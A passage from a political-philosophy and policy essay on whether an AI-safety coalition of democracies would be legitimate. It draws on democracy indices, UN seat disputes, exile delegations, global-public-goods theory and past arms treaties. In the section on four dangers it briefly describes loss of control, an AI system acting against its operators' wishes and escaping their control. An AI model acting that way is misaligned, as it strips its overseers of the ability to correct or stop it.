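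Indirect accountability to voters is still better than none. If the threshold let a dangerous model through, British voters could remove the government that had agreed to it, while Chinese citizens could not. Parliaments could also question ministers about the body's decisions, using information from journalists and campaign groups. But an AI body would have to keep some of its work secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone make one. Parliaments, journalists and campaign groups would therefore often lack the evidence to check its decisions.

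A small democracy may also have little choice about joining. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Trade Organization, which a poor country cannot stay out of without serious disadvantage. If countries could buy advanced chips only by joining an AI coalition, Lesotho's signature would be weak evidence that its people thought the rules were fair.

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, keeps state consent central to his theory but limits what it can justify. Martí, introducing his work, describes the ideal as a "fair democratic association of states", in which sovereignty depends on pursuing certain morally mandatory aims. For Christiano these include preventing environmental catastrophe, and preventing an AI catastrophe would be a natural addition. A state could then bargain over how to share the burden, but it could not refuse to cooperate merely because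 its voters preferred to do nothing. A bargain between a powerful state and a desperate one would also not be fair just because both had signed it.

Álvarez objects in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* that this account still underestimates how far international legitimacy should constrain national democracies. The objection is relevant to AI because an elected government has a strong incentive to protect local jobs and tax revenue but little incentive to protect foreigners from its companies' mistakes.

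In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), the philosopher David Lefkowitz argues that institutions without democratic procedures or fair negotiations can still have some legitimacy because they help people do what they already have reason to do. The US-China channel for AI incidents could have some legitimacy on this basis, since it could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding whether or not China's leaders were democratically elected.

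### Rules for people outside

Consent among members can justify rules for members. If ten democracies agree to test their own companies' models, they are governing themselves, and China has no obvious ground for complaint. But if they offer chips to outsiders who adopt their rules and deny chips to those who refuse, they are rewarding compliance and penalising refusal. By Buchanan and Keohane's definition, they are claiming to rule countries that never agreed to be ruled by them.

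Democracies can reply that nobody has a right to buy their chips. That is a reasonable defence of an export control, particularly where the buyer might use the chips for weapons, but a weaker one of a coalition that uses its control of most of the supply to write rules for the world. The coalition might still be right to act, for example to prevent a catastrophe, but it would have to justify its rules by their effects, because its voters cannot consent on behalf of people outside it.

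In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects to Amodei's plan, arguing that people expected to comply with rules should have had some part in shaping them, and that a coalition claiming democratic authority weakens its claim by excluding others. He proposes giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing standards. Many of these states have weak health systems or poorly defended infrastructure.

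Giving a government a seat does not necessarily mean its people are represented. A general who has abolished elections could use the seat to demand better surveillance software. Excluding the general also leaves the population unrepresented, and the coalition needs to answer their claims whichever government it recognises.

Requiring members to be democracies would affect many people. According to Nord and colleagues, only 7% of the world's people live in liberal democracies and 74% live in autocracies. The second estimate depends heavily on V-Dem's decision to count India, which has nearly 18% of the world's population, as an autocracy. If V-Dem counted India as a democracy, the share living in autocracies would fall to about 56%.

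### When the leading AI state is the disputed case

A coalition would have little difficulty classifying China or Norway. The United States, the leading AI power, is a harder case.

In March 2026 V-Dem reported that, for the first time in more than 50 years, the United States was no longer a liberal democracy, though it still classed the country as an electoral democracy. On V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy, the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. The country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 in 2025 alone. The largest change was in Congress's ability to constrain the president, which fell by almost a third in a year to its lowest level in over a century.

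The electoral part of the score barely moved, partly because V-Dem's experts reassess the quality of a country's elections only in years when it holds them. The 2025 figure therefore relies on the 2024 vote, which V-Dem considers free and fair. The midterm elections of November 2026 will first count in the next annual report.

Some observers judge the United States more harshly than V-Dem does. Nord and colleagues cite the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky, who says the country now has a form of authoritarianism, and the Steady State, a group of more than 300 former security and intelligence officials, which sees it moving in that direction. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) is closer to V-Dem's verdict and describes the country as still having free and fair elections but slipping towards a democratic grey zone.

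Freedom House, however, still rated the United States Free in its 2026 report. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy, arguing that experts' scores might partly reflect their growing pessimism. They found that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, had changed little. Little and Meng were writing before Trump's second term, so their argument does not rebut V-Dem's verdict on 2025, and much of V-Dem's case rests on documented events such as the dismissal of independent inspectors. But a government that loses its status under an expert index could still cite their argument to contest the decision.

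The choice of threshold would therefore decide whether the United States, the leading AI power, could join. On V-Dem's figures, it would qualify as an electoral democracy but not as a liberal democracy, the standard closer to Buchanan and Keohane's condition that consenting states respect rights. No coalition built around American chips would choose a rule that excluded the United States, so outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the founders had chosen the members first and then defined democracy to fit them.

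An independent panel could reduce that suspicion if its decisions were binding. In 2007, the governments of the Community of Democracies overrode expert advice on Iraq and Russia. An AI coalition would have even more reason to overrule a panel that wanted to exclude its main supplier of chips.

A leading democracy may also withdraw its consent. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues note in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* that earlier research consistently found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to join international organisations, but that several democracies have recently wavered while authoritarian states have increased their commitments. Buchanan and Keohane's standard could accommodate one departure, but a series of departures would leave an AI body with little democratic authority, even if its rules had not changed.

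### Other tests, and the cost of admitting friends

Democratic consent is only one part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard. The table lists the other parts and how a coalition of democracies might fall short of each.

| Test | What it requires | How an AI coalition might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent violation of the least disputed human rights | Members use shared systems to track and jail peaceful critics |
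| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits at acceptable cost | A wider body could inspect more of the laboratories that pose a danger |
| Institutional integrity | Conduct broadly matches stated procedures and goals | Members call the coalition democratic but admit useful monarchies |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can obtain reliable information and contest the body's goals and whom it answers to | Officials refuse to explain why they approved a model |

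An institution's claim to rule grows stronger as it meets the three substantive tests more fully. Failing one does not necessarily make it illegitimate if it can correct the fault and the alternatives are very bad. The last test helps outsiders judge the others. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a seller who will not let a mechanic inspect a used car. The buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with the car.

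None of the tests in the table requires every member to be a democracy. Buchanan and Keohane do criticise the UN Commission on Human Rights for admitting notorious abusers, including Libya, which chaired it in 2003. But Libya was violating the standards the commission existed to promote. The closest equivalent in an AI safety body would be a member that let its companies release dangerous models, and an elected government could do that too.

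Selective admission is mainly a problem of integrity. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Organisations with democracy clauses have similarly spared geopolitically important states. If an AI coalition admitted Qatar for its money and energy but rejected a poorer monarchy for being undemocratic, its stated reason for the rejection would be false.

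Admitting a monarchy to a coalition of nine democracies would not cancel the consent of those nine governments or their electoral mandates. But the coalition could no longer justify excluding other states by saying that it accepts only governments that answer to their people. It would have to give its actual reason, such as military trust or protection against theft, and apply that reason to democracies as well.

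### What the public believes

Survey experiments offer some evidence on whether people care if the governments behind a rule are democratic. Bae tested this with 1,227 people in Australia and 1,134 in the Philippines. Participants read about members of a foreign opposition party who had fled repression and whose government wanted them back. Some then read that international law required respect for human rights, which favoured letting the refugees stay. Others read that it required respect for national sovereignty, which favoured returning them. Bae also varied whether the text described the law's supporters as democracies, non-democracies or a mixture of both, or did not mention any.

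The sovereignty argument reduced support for admitting the refugees by about 9% in Australia and 13% in the Philippines, compared with people who read no legal argument. It did so whoever endorsed it, including autocracies. The human rights argument had no clear average effect in Australia. In the Philippines, it increased support when both democracies and non-democracies endorsed it or when the text named no supporters, but it did not clearly do so when only one of those groups endorsed it. Endorsement by both groups also raised, by about 13 percentage points, the share of Filipinos who expected a UN legal body to let the refugees stay.

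The Philippine result suggests that an AI body's rules might look less partisan if rival kinds of government supported them. But only about a hundred people read each version, and the effect, estimated at 13 points, could plausibly be as low as 4 or as high as 22. A refugee dispute also differs greatly from AI testing, and endorsing a law is different from running an organisation.

Other research gives democratic leadership more weight. A 2025 study by Arias and Hulvey, cited by Bae, found that people around the world generally view the United Nations favourably but consider it less legitimate when its leadership passes to actors who seem at odds with its liberal character. In a 2026 study by Chaudoin and Lim, also cited by Bae, people were sceptical of allegations linked to the International Criminal Court when the United States made them, but not when countries outside the main geopolitical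 camps did. People may therefore distrust a democratic government's claims if they think it has an interest in the outcome.

People also judge international organisations on more than their membership. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, a survey experiment in four countries, found that an organisation's procedures and performance both affected popular belief in its legitimacy. The experiment concerned the organisation's own procedures, so it does not show that people want its members to be democracies. An AI body might earn trust by deciding fairly and preventing accidents even if it had autocratic members, and a serious failure could destroy that trust even if all its members were democracies.

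### Whether democracies govern AI more safely

A coalition of democracies would have a stronger claim to rule on grounds of comparative benefit if its members controlled AI risks better than other governments. There are good reasons to expect this, because in a democracy journalists can expose a cover-up, courts can protect an employee who reports a danger, and voters can punish ministers who ignored it. The Soviet authorities, by contrast, publicly acknowledged the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident only after monitors in Sweden had detected radiation.

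Democracies' record on AI is less encouraging. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the 2025 AI statement by the G7, a group of seven large democracies, did not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier the same governments had asked developers, in a voluntary code, to test for biological threats. Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on AI ethics at the 2025 Paris summit. Both then dropped "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes, and the United States also gave its institute the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation.

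Kraus attributes much of the change to the Trump administration, but France had already changed its position. It had proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them in late 2023. By then the French company Mistral was raising large sums to build such models, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that compliance costs could put the company out of business. Elected governments respond to companies and investors as well as to voters, and the benefits of a successful AI company are easier to see than the accident a rule might prevent.

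Kraus also lists evidence on the other side: California had adopted 18 new AI laws, Texas and Utah had passed their own, and several national institutes were still testing models together. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public many generative AI services, a stricter requirement than most democracies had at the time. But much of that assessment polices political content, so it is weak evidence that China takes greater care over catastrophic risks.

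Most frontier AI is in two countries, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of democracy from differences in wealth, industry and strategy. It also matters whether the institutions that are supposed to make democracies safer still work. V-Dem's freedom of expression score for the United States fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, while congressional oversight of the executive weakened sharply. If an engineer discovered a dangerous fault in an American model, and the company and the government preferred to keep it quiet, the engineer would depend on free expression and congressional oversight to bring it to light.

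## What exclusion means for people living under autocracies

About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, live in autocracies, according to Nord and colleagues. An AI coalition that admitted only democracies would exclude more than four times as many people as one that excluded only China, which has 1.4 billion. Most of those outside China live in countries where nobody has built a frontier model, so the wish to stay ahead of Chinese laboratories is no reason to exclude them.

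Our World in Data, a research website that uses V-Dem's categories, finds that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall, although the country still holds multiparty national elections.

### Who should have a say

People can claim a say in a decision on two grounds. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone who must obey it. Both apply to people rather than governments, so neither lets a coalition ignore people because their rulers have abolished elections.

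The two principles can lead to different conclusions when a coalition's rules affect non-members. The table applies them to three rules an AI coalition might adopt.

| Rule | Person outside the coalition | Affected? | Subject to the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in member states must test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon | A nurse in Bangladesh | Yes, because a pandemic could reach Bangladesh | No |
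| Companies in member states may not sell advanced chips to countries without similar testing laws | A software engineer in Kazakhstan | Yes, because the engineer's employer cannot buy the chips | Disputed |
| Anyone abroad who uses the coalition's chips must report large training runs | A data-centre manager in the United Arab Emirates | Barely, if the report takes an hour | Yes |

The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected by a decision can depend on what the decision is. The nurse would be badly affected if the coalition rejected the testing rule and a pandemic followed, but might never hear of the rule if the coalition adopted it and nothing happened. The coalition must choose the voters before it knows what they will decide, so it would have to include everyone who might be affected, which for a catastrophic risk means everyone alive. An AI body could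 not hold votes on that scale, but it could take evidence from people outside its membership and answer their objections.

The all-subjected principle gives fewer people a claim, but it allows a coalition to do outsiders great harm as long as it gives them no orders. Its supporters also have to decide what counts as an order. The chip rule binds only the seller, but it is meant to make Kazakhstan change its laws. That counts as ruling under Buchanan and Keohane's definition, so the engineer would have a claim under both principles, while the nurse has one only under the all-affected principle.

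### The charge of double exclusion

A democracy-only coalition refuses a government a seat because its people cannot vote it out of office. Those people already have no say at home, and the refusal also denies them any voice the seat would have given them abroad. Critics can fairly object that this second exclusion penalises them for what their rulers did. Russians who opposed the invasion of Ukraine, for example, lost access to the European Court of Human Rights along with everyone else in the country.

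Defenders of a democratic coalition can reply that the seat never gave these people a voice, because an autocrat's ambassador follows the autocrat's instructions and citizens can't replace either of them. They can therefore argue that refusing the seat reduces the ruler's influence without taking any from citizens.

Autocrats sometimes want the same things as the people they govern. In 2001 Zimbabwe's ambassador helped lead a campaign by African governments at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to let poor countries override drug patents during health emergencies such as AIDS. WTO members confirmed that right in November. Four months later, the Commonwealth suspended Zimbabwe over a violent election. President Mugabe's government was attacking its opponents while helping to secure cheaper medicines that those opponents might need. Brazil, India and South Africa also wanted the change, so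 the campaign might have succeeded without Zimbabwe, but Zimbabweans would then have had to rely on foreign governments wanting the same thing.

An autocracy's rulers and citizens would share some interests in AI. Kazakhstan's president has as much reason as any other citizen to fear an engineered pandemic or an attack on the power grid, and wants advanced chips for the economy. The interests of rulers and citizens diverge over censorship and the surveillance of opponents. People in Kazakhstan would therefore lose more if their government were absent from a body that set biological safety tests than from one that limited police use of facial recognition. Even where interests overlap, the government might bargain for chips on behalf of hospitals and then give the chips to the security services.

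### Myanmar and Afghanistan at the United Nations

Since 2021, the UN envoys of Myanmar and Afghanistan have opposed the people who rule their countries. These cases give some idea of how much a UN seat helps a population when its rulers do not control the seat.

Each year the General Assembly appoints nine states to a Credentials Committee, which checks each delegation's papers. The papers must come from a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, but two rival authorities may each claim to hold those offices. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024) records two letters each for Myanmar and Afghanistan, with each country's letters naming different representatives. The committee postponed both decisions without a vote, as it had since 2021. The Assembly also accepted the first postponement without a vote, according to UN News' *General Assembly defers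 decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*. The existing envoys keep their seats in the meantime.

Myanmar's UN envoy, Kyaw Moe Tun, refused to serve the generals who overthrew the elected government in February 2021. In September 2026 the military-backed government said it had revoked his status, and it wants to replace him with a former colonel. On 2 December the UN's credentials committee again postponed its decision on the seat, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). The postponement probably suits China, Russia and the United States, which all sit on the committee, because it commits none of them to either side. A statement by 191 civil society organisations, published as Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), reads too much into the postponement when it welcomes it as a principled decision and a public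 rejection of the military's leader.

Kyaw Moe Tun's mandate comes from the 2020 election, in which the authorities kept nearly all Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, from voting. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya through military operations in 2016 and 2017, when an elected civilian government shared power with the army. Kyaw Moe Tun has a far better claim than a colonel to speak for most people in Myanmar, and the exiled government he represents has promised to replace the citizenship law that excluded the Rohingya. But the Rohingya had almost no part in choosing him or that government. The organisations that support him also acknowledge that the seat does not protect civilians. DVB reports that military airstrikes killed at least 100 people in the two weeks after the Court's ruling.

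Afghanistan's envoy, Naseer Ahmad Faiq, is in a weaker position, because the government he served collapsed when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and no recognised government in exile replaced it. Other states still elected him a vice-president of the General Assembly's current session, according to Amu TV's *Afghanistan’s UN envoy elected vice president of General Assembly*. But he did not address the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, the sixth year in a row, starting in 2021, that Afghanistan did not speak there (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*).

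Afghanistan's UN contributions have also gone unpaid. The foreign ministry in Kabul used to pay them, and after more than three years without payment the country could not vote on a resolution about Palestinian statehood in May 2024, according to Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Temporarily Loses UN Voting Rights Due To Unpaid Dues*. Amu TV's *Afghanistan’s request for voting rights at UN General Assembly rejected again* reports that an exemption was refused a second time. Faiq has called the loss of the vote technical rather than political. The rule is technical, but the Taliban collect Afghanistan's taxes and have little reason to pay contributions that would let an opponent vote.

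Ariana News' *Afghanistan marks 80 years of UN membership amid ongoing dispute over representation* (2026) reports that the Taliban were still demanding Afghanistan's UN seat in November 2026. If they got it, a government that bars Afghan girls from secondary school would represent them at the UN. On other matters, the Taliban's demands are closer to what many Afghans need. They want the United States to release central bank reserves it froze in 2021, which could help a very poor population but could also strengthen the Taliban.

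The UN has not given the Taliban Afghanistan's seat, but in mid-2024 Taliban officials met foreign envoys at UN-led talks in Doha on drugs and the economy. They had earlier insisted on being the only Afghans at the talks, and the UN met Afghan women's groups separately. A government without a seat can therefore still defend some interests it shares with its people, but it may demand that others who speak for them be kept out.

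Keeping an ousted government's envoy does not always favour the people either. The Khmer Rouge had killed well over a million Cambodians by the time Vietnam drove them from power in 1979. The UN General Assembly still let their envoys keep Cambodia's seat for years, mainly because China, the United States and several of Vietnam's neighbours opposed the Vietnamese occupation.

China has no recently ousted elected government whose envoy could take the seat. A coalition that excluded Beijing but wanted to hear from people in China would have to find another way to do so.

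### Belarusian and Russian exiles in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has tried to hear from people whose governments have no seat. In *A democratic future for Belarus* (2024), it welcomed two exiled bodies, a cabinet and a Coordination Council, as representing the people's "legitimate democratic aspirations". That September it allowed Belarus's exiled opposition to send three representatives and three alternates. According to Reform.news' *Coordination Council Forms Belarusian Democratic Forces Delegation To PACE*, they can take part in most committees and speak with the chair's permission, but they cannot vote or join plenary sessions. They also cannot sit on the committees that monitor member states, oversee the Assembly's rules and help choose judges for the European Court of Human Rights.

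The delegation has had some influence despite these limits. It lists work on more than ten Assembly reports among its achievements, according to Reform.news' *PACE President Supports Expanding Belarusian Delegation’s Role*.

The Coordination Council chooses the delegation and holds online elections for its own members. In May 2026, 2,113 people voted, down from 6,723 in 2024, according to Reform.news' *2,113 People Voted in the Coordination Council Election*. Belarus has about nine million people, and OSW (2024), a Polish research institute, cites an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 Belarusian emigrants in the EU alone. The number of voters in 2026 was equal to about 1% of that emigrant group.

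The attack on the voting site probably explains little of the fall in turnout. Attackers flooded the site with 24 billion requests, but it stayed available for 95% of the voting period, and its technical head could identify only 73 people who had definitely been unable to vote. OSW took the low turnout in 2024 as a sign that Belarusians have limited interest in exile politics, but it also said that fear of repression had deterred people inside the country. A small vote under these conditions is not evidence that Belarusians prefer President Lukashenko, but it leaves the delegation unable to show how many people it speaks for.

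When the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) created a platform for Russian exiles in October 2025, it noted that Russia's democratic forces have no single political structure, so it set its own criteria for participants. They must share the Council of Europe's values, recognise Ukraine's territorial integrity unconditionally, and work for regime change in Russia. Exile organisations nominate candidates, PACE's president proposes a list, and its leading body approves it.

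This procedure deliberately selects people who agree with the Assembly on the war. They can give it informed advice, but their views do not show what most Russians think. Participants must reject the annexation of Crimea, which large majorities have consistently supported in Russian opinion polls. Fear makes those polls unreliable, but the selection procedure provides no better evidence of public opinion.

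Many opponents of the Kremlin are also absent. The foundation Alexei Navalny created refused to take part, citing a lack of transparency and restrictive conditions (The Moscow Times, 2026). Djamboulat Souleimanov, a Chechen leader whose application failed, complains that Russia's oppressed peoples are represented only formally (Ukrinform, *Imperialist politicians join PACE platform for dialogue with Russians*). Iromashvili (2026), in *The other Russia that is not*, doubts that the exiled opposition has genuinely accepted responsibility for the harm Russia has done.

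Exiles also have interests of their own. A statement by the Anti-War Committee of Russia, an exile group, lists visas, residence permits and the rights of Russian speakers in Europe among the platform's subjects. These matter much more to someone in Vilnius who cannot safely go home than to a teacher in Omsk. In AI policy, an exiled engineer might want work permits and access to Western models, while people still in the country might care more about whether local hospitals can buy chips.

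### Civil society, scientists and citizens' assemblies

Campaign groups can bring evidence that a government would hide, but they represent their members or a cause, and few can work openly under a harsh autocracy. Governments can also create friendly groups to fill the places reserved for civil society. At the UN, 19 states decide which organisations receive official access, and any of them can delay an application by asking more questions. Elected governments also obstruct critics this way. India used such questions to delay an application from a network that opposes caste discrimination for nearly 15 years.

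Scientists find it easier to work across political borders. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They spoke as experts, not as elected representatives. A Chinese scientist can warn about biological weapons without contradicting the Communist Party, but would take a serious risk by criticising the surveillance of Uyghurs. Scientific contacts therefore work best on dangers that governments and their people both want to avoid, and are least useful to people who need protection from their own government.

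A global citizens' assembly selects ordinary people by lottery, gives them evidence and asks them to agree on recommendations. In 2021, the organisers of an assembly on climate change drew 100 locations at random, weighted by population. Local groups then recruited candidates, and a second lottery chose the 100 members. If a 100-member assembly on AI matched the world's population, about 74 members would live in countries that V-Dem classifies as autocracies, including about 17 in China.

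This channel comes closest to the all-affected principle, but a sample of 100 would miss many small groups. The Rohingya, who number about two million worldwide, would have roughly a one in forty chance of getting even one member. The organisers can also influence the answer through their choice of question and experts. An autocratic government could stop recruiters from working, choose the candidates itself or question members when they got home. Members who expected to be questioned would have good reason to say only what their government wanted to hear.

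## Whether control of catastrophic AI risk needs every state

Excluding an autocracy from an AI regime may deny its people a say in the rules and make everyone else less safe. Ryan points out in his reply to Amodei that an engineered virus or an AI system that had escaped human control would not stop at the borders of a coalition of democracies. But the case for including every state depends on the danger, because some global problems need every state's help while others can be solved by a single state.

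### How countries' efforts combine

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett sorts such problems by how countries' efforts combine. Suppose three countries make efforts worth 9, 5 and 1.

- In a best-effort problem the largest effort decides the result, so the world gets 9. One country could deflect an asteroid and save everybody.
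- In a total-effort problem the efforts add up, so the world gets 15. A cut in greenhouse gases helps equally wherever it happens.
- In a weakest-link problem the smallest effort decides, so the world gets 1. Smallpox threatened every country until health workers contained the last naturally occurring case, in Somalia in 1977.

Somalia was then a military dictatorship, so the smallpox eradication campaign would have failed if it had worked only with democracies. The campaign cost about $100 million in international assistance, and Barrett's chapter puts the benefit to the world at about $1.35 billion a year. In Resources for the Future's *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, he doubts that the campaign could succeed today, because Somalia's government collapsed in 1991. A state whose failure could undo a global effort may need money and working institutions more than elections.

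*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same categories to safety measures. A breakthrough in making AI systems reliable would be a best effort, shared testing standards need a total effort, and basic monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy AI is a weakest-link problem. The dangers are harder to classify because most combine more than one type.

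### Four dangers

Engineered pandemics come closest to a weakest-link problem. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in this class because a pathogen released in one country would threaten all the others. An attacker would need only one capable AI model without safeguards. If a company published such a model for anyone to download, the attacker could run it in a country with no AI industry. Prevention therefore depends on every state whose companies could release such a model, and on states with firms that make DNA to order. However, one country can develop a vaccine that protects people everywhere.

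Protection against cyberattacks depends less on the least careful developer or state. One careless developer could still give criminals around the world AI tools for attacks, and a single state could shelter those criminals. But a hospital that updates its software is safer whatever other countries do, and when a company fixes a widely used program, users everywhere can install the fix.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Only a few developers are close to building a system that could do this on a global scale, so the weakest link is the least careful of them. Finding a reliable way to control advanced systems is a best-effort problem, since a single laboratory might solve it, but the discovery would protect the world only if every capable developer used it.

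A government that uses AI for repression mainly harms its own people. Norway's decision not to use AI this way does not protect anyone in Belarus, and a universal treaty would rely on the worst offenders to police themselves. Democracies can stop their own companies from selling surveillance tools, although one willing supplier elsewhere can undo much of the effect. The case for a democracy-only club is strongest for this kind of harm, because its members could act on repression without the agreement of the governments responsible.

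*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, finds that rival powers increasingly worry about the same four risks, which do not include repression: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. To include China, an international regime would probably have to leave out limits on repression, which Amodei's coalition would make a condition of joining.

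### Ten developers

A simple calculation shows what a regime could gain or lose from wider membership. Suppose ten developers could each cause a global catastrophe. Outside a safety regime, each has a 2% chance of doing so each year. Inside the regime, strict rules and inspections cut that chance to 0.2%. The joint risk is the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe, or 1 minus the chance that none does.

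| Arrangement | Calculation | Joint risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| No regime | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ | 18.3% |
| All ten under strict rules | 1 − 0.998¹⁰ | 2.0% |
| Eight under strict rules, two outside | 1 − (0.998⁸ × 0.98²) | 5.5% |
| All ten under weaker rules, at 1% each | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | 9.6% |

When two developers stay outside the strict regime, they account for about 70% of the remaining risk, so the members have a strong reason to bring them in. But if admitting them requires looser rules that let every developer's risk rise to 1%, the total risk is higher than if they had stayed out. Universal membership under looser rules is safer only if each developer's risk stays below about 0.56%. At 1%, the strict regime would be safer even with four developers outside.

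The example also shows that a partial regime can be valuable. Eight careful developers reduce the joint risk from 18.3% to 5.5% even though two stay out, whereas in a pure weakest-link problem they would achieve nothing unless the other two joined.

The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the ten risks are equal and independent. If the two outsiders were the most advanced developers, excluding them would leave a greater risk. If all ten copied the same flawed technique, their failures would tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one failure would be lower than in the table.

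The calculation also assumes that outsiders behave the same whether or not a regime exists. They might speed up while their rivals slow down, or attract developers who want to escape the rules. If the risk from each of the two outsiders doubled to 4%, the joint risk would rise to 9.3%, almost as high as under the weaker universal rules. The calculation assumes that members comply, too. If the two outsiders joined and then ignored every rule, the joint risk would still be 5.5%, or more if membership gave them better chips.

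*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a steady pace. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a firm that is behind adds no risk of its own. Both firms race when the risk is low, and the leader holds back when it is high. In between, either pattern can persist. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

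The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If AI risk works this way, a regime would mainly need to include the leading developers and have reliable information about what they are building. It could leave other developers alone until they approached the frontier.

### What earlier agreements achieved

Ryan argues that the nuclear age produced institutions designed "for rivals as well as friends". Three of the best-known treaties on global dangers admitted autocracies, while supplier groups such as the Australia Group stayed much smaller.

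| Agreement | Participants | Main achievement | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 191 parties | Only nine states have nuclear weapons | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Nearly every state | By 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
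| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Every UN member | Members phased out almost 100 chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Factories in eastern China secretly made a banned gas in the 2010s |
| Australia Group, 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | Members apply common export controls to materials for chemical and biological weapons | A cult made sarin inside Japan, a member, and attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995 |

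In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped prevent that, although American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan also reduced their need for a bomb. Membership did not guarantee compliance. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while party to the treaty, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

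The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a nearly universal treaty can still penalise a member. In April 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights because it had used chemical weapons, not because of how President Assad had come to power. But the suspension came four years after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The treaty also lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no government used that power in the treaty's first 25 years.

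The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a treaty can gain members while becoming stricter. Two dozen countries signed it in 1987, when it only required them to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging gases. It later banned those gases, and every state joined. Barrett attributes this participation to trade restrictions on countries that stayed out and, from 1990, payments that covered poorer members' extra costs.

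An AI treaty would lack two of the protocol's advantages. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, points out that the banned gases had cheap and effective substitutes. A company that gives up a more capable AI model has no equivalent to sell instead. Scientists could also detect the Chinese factories' emissions from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, without anyone's permission. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not which model it is training.

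The Australia Group expects members to run effective export controls, which is a conduct condition. It does not require free elections, and Türkiye is a member. A small group of suppliers can agree on detailed lists more easily than 190 governments can, and outsiders sometimes follow. China adopted similar controls in 2002 without becoming a member. But export controls cannot stop someone from making a weapon at home, as the Tokyo attack showed, so the group supplements the universal treaties but could not replace them.

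### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Support for joint restraint on AI grew in 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September for slower development at the frontier, and that industry leaders including Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, discussing an Anthropic report on the conditions for a pause, concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part.

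The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods, has drafted a full treaty. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. The draft has four main controls:

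- Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- A run of more than 10²² calculations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
- Owners of more than 16 top-end Nvidia chips of the 2022 generation, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.
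- States outside the treaty could not obtain AI chips or the equipment to make them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. On these 2025 estimates, adding China delays catch-up far more than any other single step, but the halt eventually has to cover everyone. They expect most states to join once the two powers lead, and propose sanctions or stronger measures against any state that tries to build superintelligence.

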